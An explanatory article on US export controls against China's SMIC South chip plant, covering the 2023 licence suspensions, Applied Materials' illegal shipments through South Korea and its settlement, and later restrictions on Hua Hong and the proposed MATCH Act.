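# The US Commerce Department letters that halted shipments to SMIC South

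## SMIC South and the licences that let American firms supply it

SMIC South is a chip factory in Shanghai that belongs to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. In late 2023 the US Commerce Department suspended the licences under which American firms were still supplying the plant. The firms held these licences even though Washington had by then restricted sales to SMIC for three years and sales to advanced Chinese chip plants for one.

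SMIC took in about $9.3 billion in 2025, which gave it 5.3% of the world market and third place, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. It built SMIC South, legally named Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation, to make 14-nanometre chips and later generations. (The numbers are labels for generations of manufacturing and no longer measure anything on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that packs in more transistors.) According to SMIC's circular to shareholders, *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020), the plant could process 6,000 wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month at the time, and the target was 35,000.

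Chinese public money paid for much of the plant. Under the deal in the circular, two national and two Shanghai investment funds would own about 61.5% of it and SMIC 38.5%, though SMIC kept four of the seven board seats and the daily management. In December 2025 SMIC announced another $7.8 billion investment in the plant, again with state investors. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) describes SMIC South as the operator of all SMIC's processes at 14 nanometres and below. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) describes it as the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7-nanometre process.

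Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs its own chips and relies on foundries to manufacture them. It was SMIC's largest customer by sales in 2020, according to *The U.S. just undercut China's best shot at semiconductor independence* (Barrett, 2020). *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (Alper and Freifeld, 2024), a Reuters report from early 2024, cited experts who said SMIC South was the only SMIC factory able to make Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip. Huawei therefore depended on one plant for the most advanced chips it could get from SMIC, including its Ascend AI processors.

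### Seven nanometres without extreme-ultraviolet light

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The plant develops the coating, etches the pattern into the material beneath, and starts on the next layer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The usual approximation is

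smallest half-pitch ≈ k × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines of the older kind use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. That gives a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, so the lines can repeat every 72 nanometres at the closest. The tightest wiring in a 7-nanometre process repeats about every 40.

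Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print such lines in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China. Without EUV, a chipmaker can split the pattern for one layer across two or more masks, each with lines far enough apart for the older light to print, and expose the wafer once for each mask. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and according to earlier reports cited by heise online, SMIC copied that process.

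For every extra exposure, the plant has to coat, develop, etch, clean and measure the wafer again, so the same machines turn out fewer wafers a month. Each new pattern also has to land exactly between the lines already there. ASML is also not allowed to sell China its most accurate machines for this alignment. The limit is 1.5 nanometres, though under 1 is possible. A layer that lands slightly off can ruin a die (one chip on the wafer), and the losses compound. If, for illustration, each extra pass spoiled 1% of the dies, twenty extra passes would spoil about 18%, reducing the yield (the share of dies that work).

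A plant that works this way also uses more of everything else for each working chip, from etching gas to replacement parts for its machines.

### Machines, parts and materials

The big American makers of chipmaking machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If a plant can't buy more machines, it still has the ones already installed, so its output doesn't fall right away. The restriction affects the plant when it tries to expand or move to a finer process.

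Installed machines break down and need replacement parts and engineers who know them. Losing access to spare parts and service would hurt the plant one machine at a time, as parts wear out and its stock of spares runs low. How long that takes depends on how many spares the plant stockpiled.

Production uses up gases, chemicals and filters every day, so losing these supplies would normally affect a plant soonest, once its stocks ran out. Entegris, the only supplier Reuters named as halting shipments after the 2023 letters, sells all three, along with products for handling wafers. It sold materials and parts to SMIC South.

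This ordering is inferred from how chip plants run, and there are few figures to quantify it. Lita Shon-Roy, who heads the market research firm Techcet, told Alper and Freifeld that a sudden loss of American supplies could interrupt production at SMIC South for three to nine months, depending on inventories. Her estimate is of how long the interruption might last, not how soon it would start. She thought the plant could probably find most of its chemicals and parts in China, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. The delay would come from finding new suppliers and rigorously testing their products, and SMIC South could have done that in advance.

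### The restrictions of 2019, 2020 and 2022

The Commerce Department restricted Huawei, a SMIC customer, before it restricted SMIC. On 16 May 2019 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exporters may sell controlled goods only with a licence. The notice, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites a 13-count US indictment that accused Huawei of obtaining American goods, technology and services for Iran without permission. BIS required a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, which cover American goods and some foreign ones, and set a presumption of denial. Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020), a law firm's note on the later SMIC listing, explains that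 under this presumption BIS will probably refuse a licence unless the applicant can make a strong case that the sale would not harm national security.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended its control to certain foreign-made goods if the seller knew they were going to Huawei. Barrett described this as a ban on selling Huawei any chip made with US technology at any stage of production. SMIC used American machines, so by Barrett's description it could no longer supply Huawei, its largest customer.

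In September 2020, according to press reports, the Commerce Department wrote to the American chip industry that exports to SMIC carried an unacceptable risk of ending up in military use, and told exporters of certain equipment to apply for licences. SMIC replied that it served only civilian and commercial users. On 18 December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List.

*Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, sets out the terms of that listing. It covers SMIC and ten related companies, including Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation, whose aliases include "SMIC South". Exporters needed a licence to supply these companies with any item subject to the regulations. The presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors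 at advanced technology nodes", which the notice defines as 10 nanometres and below, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology, and BIS would decide all other applications case by case. The same terms applied to all eleven companies, so SMIC South, the group's most advanced plant, faced no stricter test than the older plants in Beijing or Tianjin.

The scope of the restriction depended heavily on the word "uniquely". EUV machines clearly met the description, but most other equipment and materials in a chip plant did not. An etching machine or a cylinder of gas used on a 7-nanometre line can usually be used on a 28-nanometre line too, and multiple exposure reaches 7 nanometres by using older equipment more often. Another law firm's note, Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, observed that BIS had not specified which items it meant.

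Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and later its chairman, warned at the time that the wording might restrict almost nothing. In a letter to the head of BIS, McCaul (2024) cited licensing data that the committee had released in October 2021, showing that over six months BIS had approved $40 billion worth of exports to SMIC and denied fewer than 1% of licences. The $40 billion is the value of exports approved, and actual deliveries may have been far lower. It covers all of SMIC and is more than four times what SMIC and its partners had planned to invest in SMIC South. The denial rate is better evidence for McCaul's complaint, since it suggests that case-by-case review very rarely led to a denial.

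In October 2022, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began requiring a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knew it was for developing or producing chips at an advanced plant in China. A plant making logic chips counted as advanced if it used a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or any process with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. It no longer mattered whether the item was unique to such chips. A filter that BIS might have allowed in 2021 now needed a licence on the same terms as an etching machine. BIS would presume denial unless the plant's owner had its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of favoured countries. By SMIC's own account, SMIC South had been making 14-nanometre wafers since 2020 at the latest, so the rule plainly covered it.

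The same rule also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before shipping or servicing equipment for a plant of this kind, even foreign equipment outside US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) counts maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishment as servicing. It also treats each building as a separate facility, which is relevant to transfers between SMIC's plants.

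### Why supplies continued after October 2022

The restrictions formally cut SMIC South off from nearly all American supplies. BIS even ruled out "licence exceptions", the standing permissions that let exporters ship some goods without applying. But licences that BIS had already granted to particular companies stayed in force. Alper and Freifeld reported that these companies could keep supplying the plant and that such licences are generally valid for four years.

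Licences usually lasted four years, so one issued in January 2021, just after SMIC's listing, would have run until January 2025, and one issued in September 2022 until September 2026. An American firm with a 2021 licence could therefore keep shipping a filter that another American firm, applying in November 2022, would probably have been refused permission to sell.

BIS had said in its guidance of 28 October 2022 that earlier licences remained valid until they expired, unless it suspended, revoked or added conditions to a specific licence. BIS was answering a question about goods under the rule's new control numbers, and a plant like SMIC South might buy other goods too. The evidence about SMIC South itself comes from the Reuters report. Entegris told Reuters that it had shipped under a valid export licence, and a person familiar with the matter said the shipments of parts and materials ran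 from October 2022 to the end of 2023. Reuters found no sign that Entegris had broken any law. Many other suppliers had stopped selling to the plant before the letters went out.

### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone whose processor was the most advanced chip China had yet produced. The analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and reported in September that SMIC had built the processor. Experts think SMIC South made it, because in their view no other SMIC factory could have produced a 7-nanometre chip. Doug Fuller, who studies the industry at Copenhagen Business School, told Alper and Freifeld he didn't think there was any doubt about it.

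McCaul later called the plant's progress a "smoking gun" for a breach of US export law, arguing that SMIC South would have had no American tools or parts if everyone had kept strictly to their licences. That doesn't follow, because licences issued before October 2022 allowed some of those sales, and McCaul wrote in the same letter that BIS had probably approved enough of them for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. The 2020 rule on chips for Huawei gives better grounds for suspicion because it covered the plant's output. An American firm's licence to sell filters to SMIC South would not by itself have allowed SMIC to make processors for Huawei.

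The Biden administration opened a review of how the chip was made, while Republicans in Congress pressed it to cut off American supplies to SMIC. Before the end of the year, the Commerce Department had turned to the licences it had left in force.

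## What the letters ordered, when, and to whom

Almost everything public about the letters comes from a single Reuters report by Alper and Freifeld, published on 21 February 2024. It said that in late 2023 the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to SMIC's American suppliers, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South. Reuters linked the move to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, but Commerce itself gave no reason. Commerce, the White House and Huawei declined to comment, and SMIC didn't reply. Reuters didn't publish any of the letters, so their wording, exact dates and most of the recipients are unknown.

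### What Entegris confirmed

Entegris is the only recipient known to have spoken on the record. It told Reuters that it halted shipments to SMIC South after receiving letters from the Commerce Department suspending permission for them. Its licence was valid until the suspension, and Reuters found no evidence of a violation.

Its statement, as Reuters reported it, contains no date or dollar figure and doesn't mention other companies. Those details come from people who asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to speak publicly. Two of them said Commerce sent dozens of letters in late 2023. Only one said the letters had stopped millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts from Entegris, and that many other companies had already quit selling to the plant. It is therefore safe to say that Commerce suspended permission to supply SMIC South, but the scale is much less certain.

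The dozens of letters did not necessarily go to dozens of companies, since Entegris alone received more than one. *US reportedly suspends permission for materials shipping to SMIC* (Hsiao, 2024), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reproduces a Bloomberg count of SMIC's suppliers that includes only 11 American firms. The count may well miss smaller suppliers, but it is consistent with Commerce having written a separate letter for each licence.

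Some letters may not have stopped any deliveries. If a company had already quit selling to SMIC South, suspending its licence only kept it from starting again. Reuters didn't explain why so many had quit. Some may have used up their licences, because BIS caps the quantity and dollar value of the goods an exporter can ship under each one.

Other outlets mostly retold the Reuters story. No known Financial Times report independently confirms the letters, and no known report describes a later round about SMIC South.

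### Suspended licences and unnamed toolmakers

Entegris and the unnamed sources all described permission to ship to SMIC South as suspended. Reuters did not report that the letters revoked licences or cut SMIC South off from American chipmaking machines. The goods Entegris stopped sending were materials and parts.

Alper and Freifeld didn't name any toolmaker as having received a letter or lost a shipment. They wrote that the letters had halted goods from "at least one supplier", so other suppliers could have been affected, including a toolmaker. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* (2026) names Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but as probable recipients of later letters about another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong.

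BIS can normally reinstate a suspended licence, but not a revoked one. The difference would matter to SMIC South only if BIS lifted the suspensions, and there is no report that it has.

### How BIS suspends a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, section 750.8 of the export regulations, makes every export licence "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". The section does not require a hearing or a finding against the exporter. If goods are already in transit, BIS can order their return or have them unloaded at any port of call.

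In March 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the section to settle when it could use this power. Under the notice that made the change, *Export Administration Regulations* (2011), BIS can stop a licensed sale even if nobody has broken the rules or is about to, because the United States has since acquired an interest in the matter, "including a foreign policy interest". BIS can also issue a temporary denial order, a harsher measure that takes away a company's export privileges for a time. According to eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, it may do so only when the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. Suspending a licence doesn't require this, so the letter to Entegris isn't evidence that the company did anything wrong.

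The words "in part" may have been useful here, because a licence covers particular goods, uses and parties, and can list several approved plants by name and location. If a supplier's licence listed both SMIC South and SMIC's older plants, BIS could suspend it only for SMIC South. Reuters described the suspensions as applying to SMIC South alone, but didn't report how BIS had written the licences.

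The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sends another kind of letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, to require a licence where a company could otherwise have shipped without one. Its power to do this for advanced chip plants is in section 744.23, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific export to a certain customer if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in advanced chip production. The deputy assistant secretary for export administration must give or direct the notice, and an oral notice must be followed by a written one within two working days.

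Suppose an American firm sells filters to SMIC South under a licence. BIS can stop those shipments by suspending the licence. If another American firm sells valves to an older Chinese plant without needing a licence, BIS can stop those shipments by sending the firm an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs one. The firm can then apply for a licence.

Entegris already needed a licence to supply SMIC South and had one, so a new licence requirement would have changed little. Its description of what happened fits section 750.8. Without seeing the letters, one can't rule out that BIS also imposed new requirements on some of the other recipients.

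A supplier with a suspended licence could apply for a new one, but BIS would now review the application under the October 2022 rule, with a presumption of denial. The supplier would probably never regain the permission that BIS had granted on easier terms.

### How much supply the letters could cut short

The suspended licences were going to expire anyway. Under the usual four-year term, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets, a licence that BIS issued just before the rule of 7 October 2022 would have run out in early October 2026. Entegris reportedly kept shipping until the end of 2023. That leaves

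October 2026 − December 2023 ≈ 2 years and 9 months

of supply that the letters could have prevented. If BIS sent some of them in November, the figure for those is about a month higher. For a licence from January 2021 it is only about a year.

Judging from the standard licence term, the letters could have cut off at most a little under three years of supply, and much less under older licences. Neither Commerce nor Reuters has said when the suspended licences were due to expire.

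Some licences may be valid beyond October 2026. BIS can set a longer term than the standard one when it issues a licence, and it can extend a licence later if the exporter asks while it is still valid, for example for a project that takes several years. It could also have approved a few applications after October 2022 despite the presumption of denial.

The caps on quantity and value limited how much the suspension could block. An exporter may exceed the dollar value on its licence by up to 10% in most cases, but it can't ship more than the approved quantity. If a licence covered 1,000 filters and the supplier had shipped 900 by the time the letter came, the suspension blocked only the remaining 100, however many years the licence had left.

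By December 2026 every standard licence from before the October 2022 rule would have expired even if Commerce had never sent a letter.

### What the order cost Entegris

In the first version of the Reuters story, Alper and Freifeld understated Entegris' 2023 sales, putting China's share at 16% of "$180 million in sales". Entegris' *Form 10-K* (2024), its annual report for 2023, gives net sales of $3,523.9 million and net income of $180.7 million, so Reuters probably mistook the profit for the sales. The updated story gives the correct figure of about $3.5 billion, but copies of the first version are still online.

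Reuters gave no exact amount for the "millions of dollars" in halted shipments. Entegris's sales in China were $566.9 million, as Hsiao reported, so losing $5 million, for example, would cut them by less than 1%. On the wrong figure, those sales would have been about $29 million, and the same loss would have been serious. Entegris's shares fell 1.9% on the day of the report.

Entegris's sales in China grew 13% from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 rule. Part of that growth probably came from CMC Materials, a maker of polishing materials that Entegris bought in July 2022, since 2023 was the first year to include a full year of CMC's sales. Entegris wrote in its annual report that export rules had reduced its ability to sell in China, and named the rules of 2020, 2022 and 2023. It didn't mention the letters or SMIC South in that passage, although the report came out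 after it had stopped shipping.

A sale that was small for Entegris could still have been important to the plant. Entegris makes filters that keep dirt out of the light-sensitive coating, liquids that clean the wafer after etching, and slurries that polish each layer flat. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several weeks, and contamination near the end can waste all the work before it. Entegris tells investors that more complex chips increase demand for its products because they take more steps and purer materials. The company has an interest in making that claim, but SMIC's repeated exposures do use more materials. It isn't public which of these products SMIC South was buying.

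### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

McCaul thought the letters had come too late. In a statement to Reuters, he called the Commerce Department's handling of them "negligent work" and said it cast further doubt on the department's ability to protect national security. Commerce declined to comment on the accusation.

He had a point about the delay. Entegris kept shipping for more than a year after BIS had decided that plants like SMIC South shouldn't get American supplies. BIS could have suspended the old licences at any time in that period, without writing new rules or finding that anyone had broken the existing ones. If it had done so in October 2022, the suspensions would have come almost eleven months before the Mate 60 Pro. It's unclear whether that would have stopped SMIC from making the phone's chip, because many suppliers had already left and the plant may have had stocks. "Negligent"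 is also a stronger charge than "late", and we can't judge it without knowing why BIS waited, which it hasn't explained.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the suspensions "out-and-out economic bullying" that would "inevitably backfire", and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. Six days after the Reuters report, the state newspaper China Daily (2024) cited experts who said the move would further harm American companies.

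The immediate harm to Entegris seems to have been slight. The embassy's prediction is more plausible over a longer period, as Chinese plants look for suppliers that Washington can't cut off. Entegris wrote in its annual report that some customers were trying to buy from domestic suppliers because of the restrictions. SMIC expected to spend about as much on plants and equipment in 2024 as in 2023. In early February 2024, two weeks before the Reuters story, it told investors that it was "sparing no effort" to diversify its suppliers and buy more from Chinese ones. But SMIC had been under American restrictions since 2020, so it had good reason to look for other suppliers long before the letters.

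McCaul kept pressing BIS after the suspensions. In November 2024, he asked it to begin checks at all of SMIC's plants in China, including SMIC South, "to verify that licenses are not being violated", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC Is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*.

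## How supplies could still reach advanced Chinese plants

The suspensions covered goods that American firms were shipping to SMIC South under licence. They didn't affect machines already in the plant or what SMIC could buy from companies outside American jurisdiction. SMIC's other plants could still buy American goods on easier terms, and Huawei could look for a second manufacturer.

### Machines already installed

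Koc and Hawkins reported in Bloomberg in March 2024 that SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's chip partly with machines from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research (*U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*). Their sources were anonymous, and some said SMIC had obtained the machines before the October 2022 rule.

According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), SMIC bought 180 chipmaking machines from Applied alone between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion, and many are still running. Most needed no export licence at the time. BIS gave no breakdown by plant, so it's unclear how many went to SMIC South.

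Washington can't take these machines back, but it can make them harder to maintain. After October 2022 Applied and Lam began pulling staff out of China, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. The suspension letters then cut off some parts and materials. But Koc and Hawkins reported that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China, which annoyed American toolmakers.

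In early 2024 Commerce officials said they had seen no evidence that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, thought SMIC couldn't do so without EUV machines because too few of the chips would work. Wennink had a commercial reason to think ASML's machines were indispensable, but he was also well placed to judge the technical problem.

### Goods sold to SMIC's other plants

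An American firm that couldn't get a licence for SMIC South might still get one for another SMIC plant. In his November 2024 letter, McCaul called it irrational that BIS could block a supplier from shipping an item to SMIC South and then approve the same item for a less restricted SMIC building next to it. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he said that wafers could pass between the two buildings over a "wafer bridge".

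With such an arrangement, SMIC could carry gas cylinders or spare parts across to SMIC South, in breach of the licence. It could also leave a machine where the licence allowed it and send SMIC South's wafers there for a single step, so that no American goods moved. The second method would be especially hard to detect from outside.

McCaul wrote that American companies and BIS had "essentially no means to verify and stop an illicit transfer" because China restricts the checks foreigners can make. He added that Chinese law allows the government to order a transfer even if it violates American law. He wanted BIS to pause every SMIC licence if China refused a full audit of SMIC's plants and books.

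He inferred diversion from the progress at SMIC South, which has other possible explanations, and his letter doesn't identify any machine or shipment as diverted. Diversion by SMIC is plausible, since it had a motive and little risk of being caught, but it remains an allegation.

### Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea

Applied Materials, an American company, admitted in a February 2026 settlement with BIS that it had sent ion implanters to SMIC through a foreign subsidiary. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

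Applied built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped them straight to the customer. In spring 2020 it began planning what it called a "dual-build" process, in which it would start a machine in Gloucester and finish it in South Korea. It expected Washington to restrict sales to certain customers, including SMIC, as possible military users.

On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied an is-informed letter requiring a licence to supply SMIC with certain goods, including the implanters. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. Applied also sought licences but didn't wait for them. On 18 December the Entity List notice extended the requirement to everything under US export jurisdiction.

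Applied feared losing SMIC as a customer. In January 2021 a manager warned that several competitors were "knocking on their door" and offering SMIC immediate delivery. The company put the implanter business at $112–150 million a year and all its business with SMIC at more than $1 billion. SMIC was impatient too, because a shortage of implanters was delaying expansion at its northern subsidiary in Beijing.

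After SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules and shipped them to Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish them. Applied's Korean subsidiary, helped by a contractor, did further assembly and testing and sent the equipment on to China. Some modules sat in storage in Korea, unmodified. Applied's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block if a shipment passed an internal checklist.

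The checklist tested whether the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machine, based largely on hours of labour. Applied's trade staff believed that a transformed machine counted as Korean. BIS replied that this test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. It considered the implanters still American because production had begun in the United States and virtually all the parts came from there.

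BIS counted 54 completed shipments, worth about $118.5 million, and two attempted ones. The schedule attached to its charges gives the destination of each. The completed shipments went to six SMIC units:

| SMIC unit | Shipments | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Northern subsidiary, Beijing | 29 | $63.3 million |
| Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million |
| SMIC South | 8 | $19.5 million |
| Tianjin | 5 | $10.0 million |
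| Shanghai | 1 | $2.0 million |
| Beijing (a separate subsidiary) | 1 | $1.4 million |

SMIC South received American machines without the required licences, though most of the shipments went elsewhere. The first machine in the scheme went there on 23 March 2021, and the plant's last one followed on 27 April 2022. The last shipment was more than a year before the suspension letters, so Applied can't have been evading them. It's not known whether the plant used these implanters for Huawei's chips. They complicate the Bloomberg account, because a machine that reached SMIC before October 2022 may have been shipped illegally.

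The penalty was twice the value of all 56 transactions:

2 × $126,250,150 = $252,500,300

The penalty was the legal maximum and, according to BIS (2026), the second-highest it had ever imposed. Applied must also carry out two audits of its compliance with export rules on chipmaking equipment for China. For three years, BIS can take away Applied's export privileges if the company fails to pay or to complete the audits. BIS added that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked at Applied. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, according to a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026).

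Applied Materials (2026) blamed its "misunderstanding" of the regulations, and BIS accepted in the order that the company had misunderstood them. That is believable up to a point. Another law firm's note, Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), says that companies widely used the same test and that BIS had given little guidance. But BIS had written to Applied about this customer specifically, and Applied moved the work to Korea only for SMIC's orders. Applied might even have got the licences if it had waited, since BIS was rarely refusing applications for SMIC at the time.

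### Machines built abroad and the December 2024 rules

The settlement makes it risky to start building a machine in America and finish it elsewhere. It leaves open how the rules treat a machine that an American company builds abroad, largely from foreign parts. Fenwick notes that BIS didn't specify how much foreign content or work would make a machine foreign.

At the time of Applied's shipments, a foreign-made machine going to SMIC generally came under American control only if

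value of controlled US parts / value of the machine > 25%

For example, a $4 million machine with $900,000 of controlled American parts has 22.5% controlled American content by value. The maker could ship it to SMIC from a factory in Asia without asking BIS for permission. Applied did ship SMIC other products that it believed were outside US jurisdiction, and BIS didn't charge it for those shipments.

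On 2 December 2024 BIS narrowed this gap by adding new "foreign direct product" rules for chipmaking equipment. Such rules, which BIS had long used, cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain few or no American parts. According to Fenwick, BIS now claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made machines going to SMIC if their makers used particular American software or technology, or production equipment derived from it. The $4 million machine could therefore need a licence despite falling below 25%.

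SMIC's listed plants already needed licences for every American product, so the package mainly changed what they could buy from other countries. It also applied to much more than SMIC. BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List and gave 16 a new designation, "Footnote 5", that brings them under the wider jurisdiction (Kyle, *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology*, 2025). It also tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside AI processors (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, 2024).

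Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions from the equipment rules. In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), the Asia Group expected both countries to announce related controls of their own in exchange. The restrictions on SMIC's purchases from those countries therefore depend partly on their governments. Extending US jurisdiction to more foreign-made machines also does not help BIS detect goods moving between plants inside China.

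### Hua Hong's Fab 6 and 8a

By 2026 SMIC South was no longer the only plant that concerned Washington. In March Reuters reported that Huali, the contract chipmaking business of Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7-nanometre process in Shanghai. Huali had begun the research at its Fab 6 in 2025, with support from SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. It planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, far below the 35,000 that SMIC once planned for SMIC South, but Huawei was reportedly preparing to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Huali.

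In April the Commerce Department told at least a handful of companies to stop shipping certain machines and materials to two Hua Hong plants, Fab 6 and 8a. Reuters' sources believed that Lam, Applied and KLA were among the recipients, according to The Standard. Hua Hong advertises only 28- and 22-nanometre technology at Fab 6. Its website doesn't list 8a, which sources believed was still under construction.

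These is-informed letters covered machines as well as materials, so they could keep a plant under construction from ever opening, or make it open late with different machines. Such a plant doesn't have hundreds of installed machines to rely on if it can't buy new ones. The suspensions at SMIC South apparently had no comparable effect.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, welcomed the letters as "overdue" but thought they would have no effect unless they covered shipments from toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. His objection is strong because Hua Hong and Huali were not under American trade sanctions at the time, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), so restrictions tied to SMIC's listing wouldn't apply to them. If the letters covered only goods already under US jurisdiction, an American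 company might still supply Fab 6 from a factory abroad. Reuters didn't report whether the letters covered other goods too.

One of Reuters' sources said that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a new plant or one switching to more advanced chips. Investors seem to have taken this seriously, as Applied's shares fell 5.8%, KLA's 4.7% and Lam's 3.1% on the day of the report. But Hua Hong might be able to replace the machines with foreign or Chinese ones, in which case the American companies would lose the sales and the plant would still get built.

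Lam still sold $2.89 billion worth of goods and services in China in the quarter to 27 September 2026, 35% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). The share had been 26% in the previous quarter and 43% a year earlier. Lam told investors that licensing rules had reduced its revenue in China and might reduce it further. But its total revenue was a record, so its Chinese sales may not have fallen in dollars since 2025, even though their share did. The figures cover all of Lam's Chinese customers, so a loss of sales to two plants could easily go unnoticed.

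### Suppliers in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe

Shon-Roy's forecast is the main evidence that SMIC South could switch suppliers of materials and parts, but she described what the market could offer and named no company that had taken over supply. The evidence on equipment is stronger for Japan and the Netherlands than for South Korea or Taiwan. FDD wrote in April 2026 that ASML had serviced installed machines in China and that Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, had sold key inputs to Chinese firms. Applied believed in 2021 that foreign competitors could quickly make most of what it sold to SMIC.

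Congress is now trying to restrict these suppliers through the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). For SMIC South, the servicing ban could matter most because it would affect the older lithography machines the plant already relies on.

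The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holiday recess, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). It would give allies 150 days to match American controls. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and the EU's trade commissioner objected that allies should agree on controls together. The White House reportedly told European officials that the initiative was Congress's own. BIS issued a new rule in November, but its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about finished chips and overseas data centres.

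### Chinese machines

Chinese toolmakers are replacing foreign ones quite quickly. They made about 35% of the machines installed at plants in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share of sales by value was lower, at about 23%, according to 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The gap suggests that Chinese firms are selling cheaper machines, or winning more orders for the simpler production steps. These are national averages for all kinds of chips, and SMIC South's share could be quite different. They also leave out the filters and chemicals that Entegris sold.

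*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for a research centre at Georgetown University (Tavenner, 2026), found that Chinese firms had made particular gains in ion implanters, the machines Applied had been anxious to keep selling. They also gained in etching, cleaning and deposition, which adds thin layers of material to the wafer. They have record orders running into 2027, but component shortages could delay deliveries, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). For now, they can probably sell more than they can deliver.

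American controls have helped create this demand. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) said the restrictions had sped up domestic toolmaking so much that dozens of firms now sell much the same products. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of the ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their profit margins mostly didn't rise. Beijing may accept thin margins if the aim is to keep its chip plants running.

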